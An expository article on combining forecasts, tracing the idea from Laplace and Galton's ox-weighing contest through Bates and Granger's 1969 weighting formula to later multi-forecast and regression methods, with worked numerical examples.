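# Combining forecasts since Bates and Granger (1969): the method, its history and its use in elections and other fields

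## What combining forecasts means, and who did it before 1969

Combining forecasts means merging several predictions of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a plain average or one that gives some predictions more weight than others. Economists, weather services, epidemiologists and election forecasters all use the method. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) counted the forecasting papers in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, and found that nearly 14% had to do with combinations by 2021. Most researchers trace the method to a 1969 paper by John Bates and the econometrician Clive Granger, who later won a Nobel Prize, but the idea of averaging several judgments is much older.

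Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, requires the averaging to follow a rule that somebody else could replicate. Adding up three economists' separate forecasts and dividing by three meets this requirement, but having the economists discuss their forecasts until they agree on a number does not. The forecasts that go into the average are called component forecasts.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

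Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, each predict the number of visitors to a small museum on four successive days.

| Day | Visitors | A | B | Average of A and B | Error of A | Error of B | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 | 101 | 100 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| 3 | 102 | 100 | 104 | 102 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 96 | −4 | +2 | −1 |

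The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Bias is the average error over time. Both forecasters have a bias of zero because their positive and negative errors cancel out, but neither is especially accurate. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors ignoring their signs, is 3 visitors for each. The mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, is 10 for each. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of 4 counts four times as much as an error of 2.

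The variance of the errors measures how widely they scatter around their average. MSE equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so the MSE and variance of an unbiased forecast are equal. If A added 3 to every forecast, the variance would stay at 10, the bias would become −3 and the MSE would rise to 19.

Error correlation measures how strongly two forecasters tend to miss in the same direction at the same time, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying A's error by B's on each day gives 16, 8, −4 and −8, which average 3. Dividing that by 10, the standard deviation of A's errors times that of B's, gives a correlation of 0.3. A and B miss in the same direction on two days and in opposite directions on the other two. The correlation is positive because the products from the shared misses add up to 24, while those from the opposite misses add up to only −12.

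A fair test of a combination is out-of-sample, meaning that it uses outcomes that played no part in building the method. Suppose a forecaster sees that A's forecast for day 1 was 4 visitors too low and adds 4 to all of A's forecasts from then on. The correction makes day 1 perfect, but on day 2, the out-of-sample test, it turns a miss of 2 into a miss of 6. Weights that a forecaster works out from past errors will likewise nearly always look good on those same errors, which is why combinations should be judged on out-of-sample results.

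### What an average can do, and where it stops

The plain average of A and B has a mean absolute error of 2, compared with 3 for either forecaster alone, and an MSE of 6.5, compared with 10. All of the improvement in absolute error comes from days 3 and 4. On day 2 both forecasts were too high, by 2 and by 4, so their average was too high by 3. On day 3 one forecast was 2 too low and the other 2 too high, so their average was right. Averaging cancels error only when the two forecasts bracket the outcome, meaning that they fall on opposite sides of it.

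The typical error is the average absolute error of the component forecasts, which is the absolute error to expect from picking a component at random. The absolute error of the average forecast is never larger than this. The average forecast's error is the average of the individual errors, signs included, and Zarnowitz (1967) pointed out in *Comparative Advantages of Types of Forecasts* that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two are equal if every error has the same sign, but the average forecast has a smaller error if even one forecast falls on the other side of the outcome. By a similar argument, the squared error of the average forecast is smaller than the average squared error of the components whenever the forecasts differ at all.

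This guarantee compares the average with a forecaster picked at random, not with the best one. On day 2 forecaster A missed by 2 and the average missed by 3, so anybody who knew in advance to trust A would have done better.

It also leaves open how large the gain will be, and that depends mostly on the error correlation. Take N unbiased forecasts whose errors all have the same variance s², and let every pair of them have the same correlation r. The variance of the average's error is the mean, over all N² ways of pairing the forecasts, of how their errors move together. In N of these pairings a forecast meets itself and contributes s². In the other N(N − 1) it meets a different forecast and contributes r·s². Adding up and dividing by N² gives

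variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

With s = 3 and r = 0.5, a single forecast has an error variance of 9. The average of two forecasts has a variance of 6.75, the average of five has 5.4 and the average of ten has 4.95. Adding more forecasts never brings the variance below 4.5, because averaging doesn't reduce the part that comes from shared errors, r·s². The rest shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so two forecasts give half of the possible reduction and three give two thirds, whatever the correlation is.

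For two forecasts the formula reduces to s²(1 + r)/2, which Clements (2017) works through in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. It gives the museum figure, 10 × 1.3/2 = 6.5. The average would be a perfect forecast if r were −1, but Armstrong reports that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to component forecasts usually drawing on overlapping information and using similar methods. With r = 0.9, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance only from 9 to 8.19.

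Equal variances and equal correlations are a simplification. When forecasters differ in quality, unequal weights should in theory do better than equal ones, but in practice they often don't. This finding is known as the forecast combination puzzle.

### Combining estimates, from Laplace to Halperin

Most of the early work dealt with estimates, not forecasts. An estimate concerns something that already has a fixed value, such as the weight of a stone or a coefficient in an equation. Errors cancel in the same way in both cases. But forecasters usually forecast the same kind of thing repeatedly, and their errors can be measured once each outcome is known. That record, which a handful of one-off estimates doesn't provide, makes it possible to weight forecasters by their performance.

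In 1818, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had two ways of estimating a regression coefficient, the number that describes how strongly one variable moves with another. One was least squares, and the other used the ranking of the observations, somewhat as a median does. He wrote that combining them could give "a result whose probability law of error will be more rapidly decreasing", meaning one with fewer large errors. In *Combining forecasts*, a review with an annotated bibliography of over 200 works, Clemen (1989) recounts that Laplace derived the combining formula from the joint distribution of the two estimators but gave up on using it because it required the distribution of the errors, which he did not know. Forecasters who try to calculate ideal weights still face a version of this problem.

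The best-known early example is Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. After he discarded 13 defective or illegible cards, 787 guesses remained. Galton treated each guess as a vote and preferred the median because a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too low or too high. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198.

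Both numbers were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, and a later attempt to correct it changed the wrong number. The median therefore missed by 11 pounds, not the 9 Galton printed. When a reader named Hooker asked for the mean, Galton replied that it was 1,197 pounds, but he never knew that this was exactly the ox's weight.

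Of the 787 guesses, 352 were too low and 434 too high. Their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so if the errors had been independent, the mean would typically have missed by around 2 pounds. The exact match took some luck, though a miss of a few pounds would have been unremarkable. But a correlation of only 0.01 between the guessers' errors would have raised the typical miss to between six and seven pounds. Galton's guessers were arguably making forecasts, since nobody could know the dressed weight until the ox was dead, but with only one outcome and no track record, there was no way to calculate how much weight each guess should get. Wallis thinks that Bates and Granger would very likely have cited the case had they known of it.

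Psychologists came to the subject separately. In 1924 Kate Gordon had people rank a set of objects by weight and averaged their rankings. The averaged ranking correlated better with the true one than the typical individual's did, and at least as well as the best individual's. A debate over her result lasted about twenty years. J. R. Stroop argued in 1932 that it followed from the mathematics of averaging ratings and then computing correlations. Gordon replied in 1935. Preston supported Stroop with a card-sorting demonstration, and Hans Eysenck did so with test theory, the mathematics psychologists use to work out how reliable a test is. According to Clemen, the statistical explanation won. Each person's ranking mixes the true order with personal mistakes, and averaging reduces the mistakes.

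The gain in accuracy from averaging is real, even though it was called an "artifact". It doesn't require anything special to happen inside a group, so averaging the output of two equations can produce it too. Gordon measured accuracy by correlation with the true order, which cannot reveal that everybody judged every object too heavy, and averaging does not reduce a bias that everybody shares.

Statisticians meanwhile looked for the best weights. In 1936 Edgerton and Kolbe converted several estimates of the same variable to a common scale and chose the weights that made the estimates differ as little as possible from one another. In 1938 Horst chose weights that spread the members of a population as far apart as possible. Neither criterion takes account of the true value. In 1961 Max Halperin came much closer to what forecasters would want by minimising the squared error of a combination of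 unbiased estimates whose errors could be correlated. Clemen concludes that the forecasting researchers of the early 1970s seem not to have known about this work.

### The first combined forecasts

A few people had also averaged actual predictions. In a study that Klugman published in 1947, soldiers guessed when the war with Germany and the war with Japan would end, and their combined guesses were substantially more accurate than the individual ones. But when Schmitt forecast city populations in 1954, combining two techniques did not improve on the better one.

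The most careful early evidence comes from Zarnowitz's 1967 appraisal of American economic forecasts. He followed 47 business economists who predicted gross national product (GNP), then the standard measure of the economy's output, six and twelve months ahead. He divided each forecaster's root mean square error (the square root of the MSE) by that of the group's average forecast over the same periods. The mean ratio lay between 1.14 and 1.37, depending on the horizon and on whether the economists were forecasting the level of GNP or its change. Between 15 and 17 of the 47 beat the group average on levels, and between one and six beat it on changes. Zarnowitz supposed that about half of them probably beat it in any single period, but few did so consistently.

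He also reported that the economists who beat the average underestimated GNP less than their colleagues, which suggests that the group shared a bias that averaging could not remove. Forecasts by individual companies ranked above the group's, perhaps partly because some of the companies forecast later in the year and had seen more data. In another group, each member predicted both total GNP and the sector or aspect of the economy they knew best. Over nine forecasts between 1955 and 1963, the average of their totals missed by $14.2 billion, while the sum of their sector forecasts missed by $10.6 billion.

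Others went beyond equal weights. In 1967, Crane and Crotty fed forecasts from exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most) into a regression, and re-estimated its coefficients as new data came in. D. J. Reid, in a 1968 paper on three estimates of gross domestic product, calculated the weights that minimised the variance of the combined error, taking into account the correlations between the estimates' errors. In his 1969 thesis at Nottingham, he gave the mathematics for more than two forecasts and tested the method on several economic series. Combining sometimes brought a small improvement, but the combined forecast was often worse than the best single one.

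Bates and Granger started from an example that George Barnard published in 1963. Barnard compared two ways of forecasting the miles flown by the world's airline passengers one month ahead, exponential smoothing and the then-new Box–Jenkins method, which models how each value in a series depends on earlier values and earlier errors. Box–Jenkins did better, but the simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either. Granger (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, a reprint of his 1989 review, remarks that the natural step after the comparison was to keep the better method and discard the other.

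Averaging a forecast with a worse one can make it more accurate. If k is the standard deviation of the worse forecast's errors divided by that of the better one's, and r is the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, the plain average beats the better forecast whenever k² + 2rk is less than 3. With uncorrelated errors, the average is better as long as the worse forecast's standard deviation is less than about 73% larger. The limit falls to about 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5% at 0.9.

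Barnard had given equal weight to two forecasts of unequal quality. The obvious question for Granger was whether a weighted combination would do even better. Wallis (2011) notes in *Combining Forecasts* that Granger's 1969 paper with Bates was the first to analyse the problem in general.

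## Bates and Granger's formula for two forecasts

Granger took up forecasting after reading an advance copy of Box and Jenkins's book in 1968. According to Wallis, he recalled in his Nobel autobiography thinking that this line of research "had great potential". He soon published two papers in the same British journal of operational research, a field that applies mathematics to the decisions of organisations. One was about forecasting when errors have unusual costs, and the other, written with Bates, was about combining forecasts.

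Granger said in 1995 that he and Bates "just developed the idea" from Barnard's airline example, as Sung (2015) reports in *On the evolution of the forecast combinations and the pooling ideas*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University. In an obituary of Granger, Graham Elliott suggests that Granger's work on causality, which asks whether knowing one variable helps to predict another, was also an influence.

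*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969, reprinted in Granger, 2001) begins with the usual practice of keeping the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. Bates and Granger thought this could make sense if the main aim was analysis, such as finding out which of two economic theories is right. But they considered it unwise for anyone who wants the most accurate forecast, because the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information".

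This information can come from different variables, as when one of the museum's forecasters looks at the weather and the other at school holidays. It can also come from different assumptions about the same variables, as when one forecaster assumes that every extra degree of heat keeps ten visitors away and the other assumes that it keeps away 10% of them. Bates and Granger warned that combining forecasts that differ only in their assumptions doesn't always improve on the better forecast, although it does in an example in their appendix. They tested this less promising case with their airline data, since exponential smoothing and Box–Jenkins both use only the past values of the series.

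### Deriving the weight

Take two unbiased forecasts, f₁ and f₂, with errors e₁ and e₂. Let s₁² and s₂² be the variances of these errors and let c be their covariance, which is the average product of the two errors. The covariance equals the error correlation times both standard deviations, so c = r × s₁ × s₂. The letter k, which stood for a ratio of standard deviations in the discussion of Barnard's example, is from here on the weight on forecast 1:

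combined forecast = k × f₁ + (1 − k) × f₂.

Granger later explained that he and Bates made the weights add up to one to keep the combination unbiased. This works because any outcome y equals k × y + (1 − k) × y. Subtracting the combined forecast from this leaves

combined error = k × e₁ + (1 − k) × e₂.

Because both errors average zero and the weights add up to 1, the combined error also averages zero. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined forecast would be 10% too low on average, or about 10 visitors a day at a museum that gets about 100, however good the two forecasts were.

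Squaring the combined error and taking the average gives its variance:

V = k² × s₁² + (1 − k)² × s₂² + 2k(1 − k) × c.

A graph of V against k is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Methodist University, finds this point by differentiating V with respect to k and setting the result to zero:

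2k × s₁² − 2(1 − k) × s₂² + 2(1 − 2k) × c = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain k gives k × (s₁² + s₂² − 2c) = s₂² − c, and so

k = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c).

The bottom of this fraction is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts are always identical, in which case the weights make no difference. Putting the best k back into V gives the smallest variance that any weighting can reach:

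minimum V = (s₁² × s₂² − c²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c).

This is never larger than the variance of the better forecast. The lecture notes leave the proof as a classroom exercise, but it takes only one step. Subtracting the minimum V from s₁² gives

gain over forecast 1 = (s₁² − c)² / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c).

The gain over either forecast is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only when the covariance of the two forecasts' errors equals that forecast's error variance.

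If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the top of the fraction for k is half of the bottom, so k is 0.5 whatever the covariance, and the plain average is the best possible weighting. If forecast 2 gets worse and worse while everything else stays the same, k approaches 1 and the combination approaches forecast 1.

### How the error correlation changes the weight

Suppose the better forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the worse forecast's errors a standard deviation of 3, so the error variances are 4 and 9. The best weights then depend on the correlation between the errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, the weight on the better forecast is (9 − 3)/(4 + 9 − 6) = 0.86, and the minimum variance is (36 − 9)/7 = 3.86.

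| Error correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | Best weight on the worse forecast | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights that ignore the correlation (0.69 and 0.31) | Variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.05 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 3.81 | 4.81 | 5.65 |

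The better forecast alone has a variance of 4. With uncorrelated errors, the best combination reduces this by 31%, even though the worse forecast has more than twice the variance. The simple average also reduces it, but by less. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weights reduce it by less than 4%, and the simple average has a higher variance than the better forecast alone.

At a correlation of 2/3, combining the forecasts brings no gain. The covariance is 2/3 × 2 × 3 = 4, the same as the variance of the better forecast. The errors of the worse forecast are then those of the better forecast plus uncorrelated noise, so the worse forecast adds no information. Wallis describes this as the only case in which combining can't help, because one of the two forecasts is already optimal. It arises whenever the error correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one.

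### Negative weights

Once the correlation goes above that ratio, the worse forecast gets a negative weight. At 0.8, the formula takes 1.24 times the better forecast and subtracts 0.24 times the worse one. If the better forecast is 100 visitors and the worse one is 110, the combination is about 97.6, below both. With positive weights a combination always lies between the two forecasts, but the negative weight moves it past the better one.

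This is easiest to understand when the correlation is exactly 1. The error of the worse forecast is then always 1.5 times that of the better one, so the gap between the forecasts shows how large the errors are. If the better forecast is 100 and the worse is 110, the outcome must be 80, which makes them 20 and 30 too high. The formula gives this result with weights of 3 and −2, as 3 × 100 − 2 × 110 = 80. At a correlation of 0.8, the gap is a much weaker clue to the errors, and the formula makes only a small correction.

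So a second forecast with a lower error correlation isn't always the better choice. The advice in the lecture notes is to choose, from two equally accurate candidates, the one whose errors have the smaller positive covariance with those of the existing forecast. In this example that advice holds for correlations up to 2/3, but a candidate with a correlation of 0.8 gives a variance of 3.81, slightly lower than the 3.86 from one with a correlation of 0.5.

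Clemen records that Bates and Granger regarded negative weights as anomalous, and a numerical example gives some support for their caution. If a forecaster believes the correlation is 0.8 and uses weights of 1.24 and −0.24, but the true correlation is 0.5, the variance of the combination is 4.86. That is higher than the variance of the simple average (4.75) and much higher than that of the better forecast alone (4). If the correlation had been 0.8, the combination would have reduced the variance from 4 to 3.81. J. P. Dickinson explained in 1975 how negative weights arise, and later writers worked out when different weighting methods produce them.

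Negative weights are familiar in finance. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to mix investments to limit risk. The same formula, with returns in place of forecast errors, gives the mix of two assets whose combined return varies least. A negative weight on an asset means selling it short, which is borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Charles Nelson pointed out the parallel in 1972, when he used a weighted combination to judge an econometric model of the American economy.

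Sung goes further and argues that Granger may have learned the method from Markowitz, which would weaken Granger's claim to have founded the field. The evidence for this is thin, because anyone who minimises the variance of a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one, will arrive at the same formula.

### Estimating the weight from past errors

The formula requires the variances and covariance of the two forecasts' errors, which are unknown. Bates and Granger therefore estimated the weights from past errors, and compared several ways of doing it. The simplest leaves out the covariance. It adds up each forecast's squared errors over a recent period and gives A a weight equal to B's total divided by the sum of both totals. A's weight therefore lies between 0 and 1 and rises as B's errors grow. Lemke (2010) credits Bates and Granger with the idea of using a moving window, which covers a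 fixed number of the latest errors and drops the oldest each time a new one is added.

Another method smooths the weight by averaging the newest estimate with the weight from the previous period. A third uses all past errors but counts recent ones more, and it can be used with or without the covariance. The museum forecasters from the first section illustrate these methods. Over the first three days, A's errors were +4, −2 and +2, and B's were +4, −4 and −2. The weights on A for day 4 would be as follows.

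| Method | Calculation | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of the last two days | 20/(8 + 20) | 0.71 |
| Average of this figure and the same method's weight for day 3 (0.62) | (0.71 + 0.62)/2 | 0.66 |
| All squared errors, each day counting twice as much as the day before | 64/(40 + 64) | 0.62 |
| The same, with the covariance | (64 − 16)/(40 + 64 − 2 × 16) | 0.67 |

All four methods give more weight to A, who had done better so far, but B was closer on day 4. Three days are far too few to show which forecaster is better. A longer window would give steadier weights, but they would adjust more slowly if one forecaster really did get worse. Smoothing and discounting balance steadiness and speed in different ways.

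Including the covariance can make the weights vary much more. On both day 1 and day 2, A and B missed in the same direction. The sum of A's squared errors was 20, the sum of B's was 32 and the sum of the products was 24. The full formula therefore gives A a weight of (32 − 24)/(20 + 32 − 48) = 2 for day 3, and B a weight of −1. The forecasts for that day were 100 and 104, so the combination is 2 × 100 − 104 = 96. There were 102 visitors, so the combination missed by 6, while A and B each missed by 2 and their simple average was exactly right. Leaving out the covariance would have given A a weight of 0.62 and a miss of about half a visitor. The full formula's weight on A falls from 2 to 0.8 with one more day of data, and to 0.5 with another.

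The denominator causes this instability. When two forecasters have made similar errors, s₁² + s₂² − 2c is close to zero, and a small change in the record can change the weight greatly. Lemke adds that the covariance is hard to estimate when the series is short or when its behaviour changes over time.

Even without the covariance, the estimated weight depends partly on luck. Clemen notes that Bates and Granger worked out when it follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This allows a rough calculation of how much luck matters. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the right weight is 0.5. A weight based on the last n errors of each forecaster will have a standard deviation of 1/(2√(n + 1)) around this value, or about 0.14 for a year of monthly forecasts. Weights of 0.36 or 0.64 would therefore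 be common, even though neither forecaster was better.

A small error in the weight raises the variance only a little, because the curve of V against k is fairly flat near its minimum. A weight that is off by d raises the variance by d² × (s₁² + s₂² − 2c). For the two equally good forecasters, estimating the weight from a year of data makes the variance of the combination about 8% higher, on average, than it would be with the right weight. The simple average avoids this loss because its weights aren't estimated, though it would lose accuracy if one of the forecasters really were much better.

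Dickinson studied the distribution of the estimated weights in 1973 and concluded that they were unreliable enough to reduce the practical usefulness of the method. In 1984, Derek Bunn and I. Topping simulated the combination of two forecasts with correlated errors. Ignoring the correlation improved the results when there were fewer than 30 past observations, the correlation was positive and the two variances were roughly equal. Many business forecasters are in this situation. Paul Newbold and Granger had already reached a similar conclusion in 1974 from tests on real series.

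### The airline test

Bates and Granger tested their methods on the two sets of airline forecasts. They calculated the weights from past errors, so a forecaster could have done the same at the time. Their main conclusion was that the combined forecasts can have a lower mean squared error than either original set. Granger later wrote that the study included some deliberately suboptimal weights as well as estimates of the optimal ones.

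This test is weak evidence that combining works in general, because it used one kind of data and one pair of methods, and Barnard's result had already shown that there was something to gain from combining them. It does show that a forecaster can get some of this gain with weights calculated from past errors. Reid's tests on economic series were less encouraging.

Bates and Granger's formula had more lasting influence than their data. The articles that followed in the same journal, by Dickinson, Bunn and others, were mostly theoretical. Sung points out that the method's early supporters were largely practitioners. Many econometricians wanted to build one good model of the economy, and they saw combining the forecasts of two models as an admission that both models were wrong.

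### Limits of the formula

One of the formula's assumptions is that neither forecast is biased. Weights that add up to one, including equal weights, can't remove a bias that both forecasts share. A forecaster can correct for a steady bias by adding each method's average past error to its forecast before combining the two, but this means estimating two more numbers.

The error record also has to be stable, as Wang and colleagues note. If, for example, Box–Jenkins does better in calm years and exponential smoothing recovers faster after a shock, weights based on the whole record will be wrong in both kinds of year. A moving window helps only if each kind lasts long enough for the weights to catch up. Weights for forecasts one month ahead may also not suit forecasts a year ahead, because a different method may do better at that range. Granger raised this problem in his 1989 review. He also remarked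 that the original set-up implicitly gave both forecasters the same information, so combining could help only if neither was making the best use of it.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise squared errors, which treats a forecast that is 10 too high as exactly as bad as one that is 10 too low. This may be wrong for a museum, where having too few guards on a busy day could be much worse than having too many on a quiet one. Wang and colleagues report that Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann studied such cases in 2004 and found that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse errors are in one direction than the other, and on whether the errors are skewed, meaning that large misses are more common in one direction. Granger had considered errors that are worse in one direction in his other paper for the same journal, but he and Bates kept to squared errors for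 combinations, which makes the formula simple.

Bates and Granger gave weights only for pairs of forecasts. With three forecasts there are three covariances to estimate, and with ten there are 45.

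## Estimating weights for many forecasts

In 1974, Newbold and Granger extended the 1969 method to any number of forecasts. The weights must still add up to one and minimize the variance of the combined error. The many variances and covariances are easier to handle in a square table.

### The formula for N forecasts

This table is the error covariance matrix, Σ. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the errors of forecasts i and j, and the diagonal entries are the variances. If you multiply each entry in row i by forecast j's weight and add the products, you get the covariance between forecast i's error and the combined forecast's error.

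With the best weights, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If forecast 3's covariance were lower than forecast 1's, moving a little weight from 1 to 3 would reduce the variance of the combined error. So the task is to find weights that make every row come to the same number.

This takes two steps. The first is to find the N numbers that make every row come to exactly 1. In matrix notation these are Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of N ones and Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ. The second is to divide each number by their total, which makes the weights add up to one:

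w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**).

The denominator is the total of the N numbers, and the smallest possible variance is 1 divided by that total. With two forecasts, this is Bates and Granger's formula.

Suppose three forecasts each have an error variance of 4. The errors of forecasts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the two forecasts come from nearly identical models. The errors of each have a correlation of 0.3 with those of forecast 3. The error covariance is 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.6 for forecasts 1 and 2, and 0.3 × 2 × 2 = 1.2 for either of them with forecast 3.

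| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Forecast 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Forecast 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 6.4 |

The numbers that make each row come to 1 are 0.102, 0.102 and 0.189. Dividing each by their total, 0.392, gives weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, and the variance of the combined forecast is 1/0.392 = 2.55. Forecast 3 gets almost half of the weight, even though it is no more accurate than the others, because its errors are the least correlated with theirs.

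The simple average has a variance of 2.67, the sum of all nine entries divided by nine. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, shows that equal weights are best exactly when all the row totals are equal. Here forecast 3's total is lower, so it should get more than a third of the weight.

A forecaster could get nearly all of this gain without a matrix by averaging the two similar forecasts first, then averaging the result with forecast 3. The weights are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the variance is again 2.55 to two decimal places. The forecaster only has to know that two of the forecasts are near-duplicates.

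Ignoring the correlations means setting every entry off the diagonal to zero. The formula then makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by that forecast's error variance. All three variances are 4, so the weights are equal again and the combined forecast's error variance is again 2.67.

The weights can also be very sensitive to small errors in the matrix. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the variance of forecast 2 as 4.8 but gets everything else right, including the correlations. An estimate from 20 past errors could easily be off by this much. The weights change from 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 to 0.53, −0.03 and 0.50. The variance of the combined forecast rises only to 2.61, because forecasts 1 and 2 are nearly interchangeable. The increase can be much larger when the formula gives two similar forecasts large weights of opposite sign.

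### Newbold and Granger's advice

Newbold and Granger tested the method on 106 economic series. They forecast each series with Box–Jenkins, with a form of exponential smoothing that tracks trends and seasons, and with a regression on the series' own past values. They combined the forecasts using several kinds of estimated weights. Weights that used the estimated correlations did poorly, so Newbold and Granger advised forecasters to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by its past accuracy.

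They presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, where several members objected to combining forecasts at all. G. J. A. Stern called combined methods "non-starters" and asked whether they risked "falling between two stools", according to R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley argued that combining could help only if the Box–Jenkins model was inadequate, because otherwise its forecast would already be optimal. Clemen recounts that other speakers, like many econometricians, also took a successful combination as a sign that the model was misspecified.

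Priestley's logic is sound, because the other methods used only past values of the series and so could have added nothing to a Box–Jenkins model that was exactly right. But forecasters rarely know the right model, and learning that the current one is wrong doesn't give them a better one. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, gives some support to both sides. In simulations where the underlying models were known, a single model that merged them generally forecast better than a combination of their forecasts. With real GNP forecasts, the estimated weights were so unstable that Kang recommended the simple average.

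Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five techniques from Newbold and Granger's paper for estimating weights. These extended Bates and Granger's methods to many forecasts. Two of the five were more accurate than the other three, the individual forecasting methods and the simple average. According to Clemen, the best combinations ignored correlations and were only slightly more accurate than the simple average.

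Allowing for correlations sometimes improves a combined forecast. When Rausser and Oliveira forecast the use of wilderness areas in 1976, least-squares weights that allowed for the covariances beat weights based on squared errors alone. Clemen suggests that differences in sample size and correlation may explain why this result differs from Newbold and Granger's. The forecasts of tourism in Hawaii that Reinmuth and Geurts combined in 1979 were a particularly favourable case because their errors were negatively correlated.

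Later researchers varied the formula that bases weights only on past accuracy. Stock and Watson made weights proportional to 1/MSEᵏ. Setting k to 0 gives equal weights, k = 1 gives the usual version, and a higher k moves weight towards the best forecasts. Aiolfi and Timmermann made weights proportional to 1/rank, so three forecasts get 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. This limits the influence of a single huge error, but Elliott points out that the weights fall off steeply even when the forecasts are about equally accurate.

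### Weights from a regression

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, treated the weights as coefficients in a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. Least squares then chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. They considered three versions:

- Sum-to-one: y = w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N + error, with weights that must add up to one.
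- Free weights: the same equation without that restriction.
- Free weights with an intercept: y = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N + error.

The sum-to-one regression is the 1969 method in another form. With two forecasts and a weight of w on forecast 1, subtracting f₂ from both sides gives

y − f₂ = w × (f₁ − f₂) + error.

The left side is e₂, the error of forecast 2, and f₁ − f₂ equals e₂ − e₁. The least-squares slope is therefore the sum of e₂ × (e₂ − e₁) divided by the sum of (e₂ − e₁)². Multiplying out the brackets gives

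w = (sum of e₂² − sum of e₁e₂) / (sum of e₁² + sum of e₂² − 2 × sum of e₁e₂),

which is Bates and Granger's formula with past errors in place of the true variances and covariance. The same holds for N forecasts, because weights that add up to one make the combined error a weighted sum of the individual errors.

The intercept can correct a bias that all the forecasts share, which weights that add up to one cannot do. If both museum forecasters are always 5 visitors too low, an intercept of 5 corrects the bias. Free weights with an intercept can also correct exaggeration. If one forecaster predicts 90 visitors when 95 come and 110 when 105 come, an intercept of 50 and a weight of 0.5 correct both forecasts. Free weights without an intercept can correct only proportional errors, such as forecasts that are always 10% too low.

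Each version includes the previous one as a special case, so it always fits the past at least as well. Granger and Ramanathan concluded that the usual weighted average should be "abandoned in favour of an unrestricted linear combination including a constant term". The museum data from the first section show the risk of doing so. The table gives the result of fitting each version to the four days, and its forecast for a fifth day if A forecast 103 visitors and B forecast 101.

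| Version | Intercept | Weight on A | Weight on B | MSE on the four days | Forecast for the fifth day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-one | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 102 |
| Free weights | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 102 |
| Free weights with intercept | −557.2 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 122.4 |

A's forecast was either 99 or 100 on all four days, and on average seven more visitors came when it was 100. The regression with an intercept therefore adds 6.5 visitors to the combined forecast for each extra visitor in A's forecast. It fits the past very well but gives absurd results as soon as A's forecast goes above 100. Four days are far too few to estimate three numbers.

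Free weights have another drawback when a series grows. If the weights add up to 0.95, a twentieth of the outcome becomes part of the combined error. The intercept offsets this at the series' past average level, but the combined forecasts fall further short as the series grows. Diebold showed in 1988 that free weights can produce combined errors that are correlated over time, even when the errors of the individual forecasts aren't. Such errors are partly predictable, so the combination wastes information. Weights that add up to one avoid this problem.

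Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that even a slightly wrong restriction can improve forecasts, because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate and so makes the estimates steadier. In his test on GNP forecasts, restricting the weights produced small gains. Trenkler and Liski (1986), in a note with the same title, proposed deciding when to impose a restriction by using an F-test, a standard check of whether the data contradict it.

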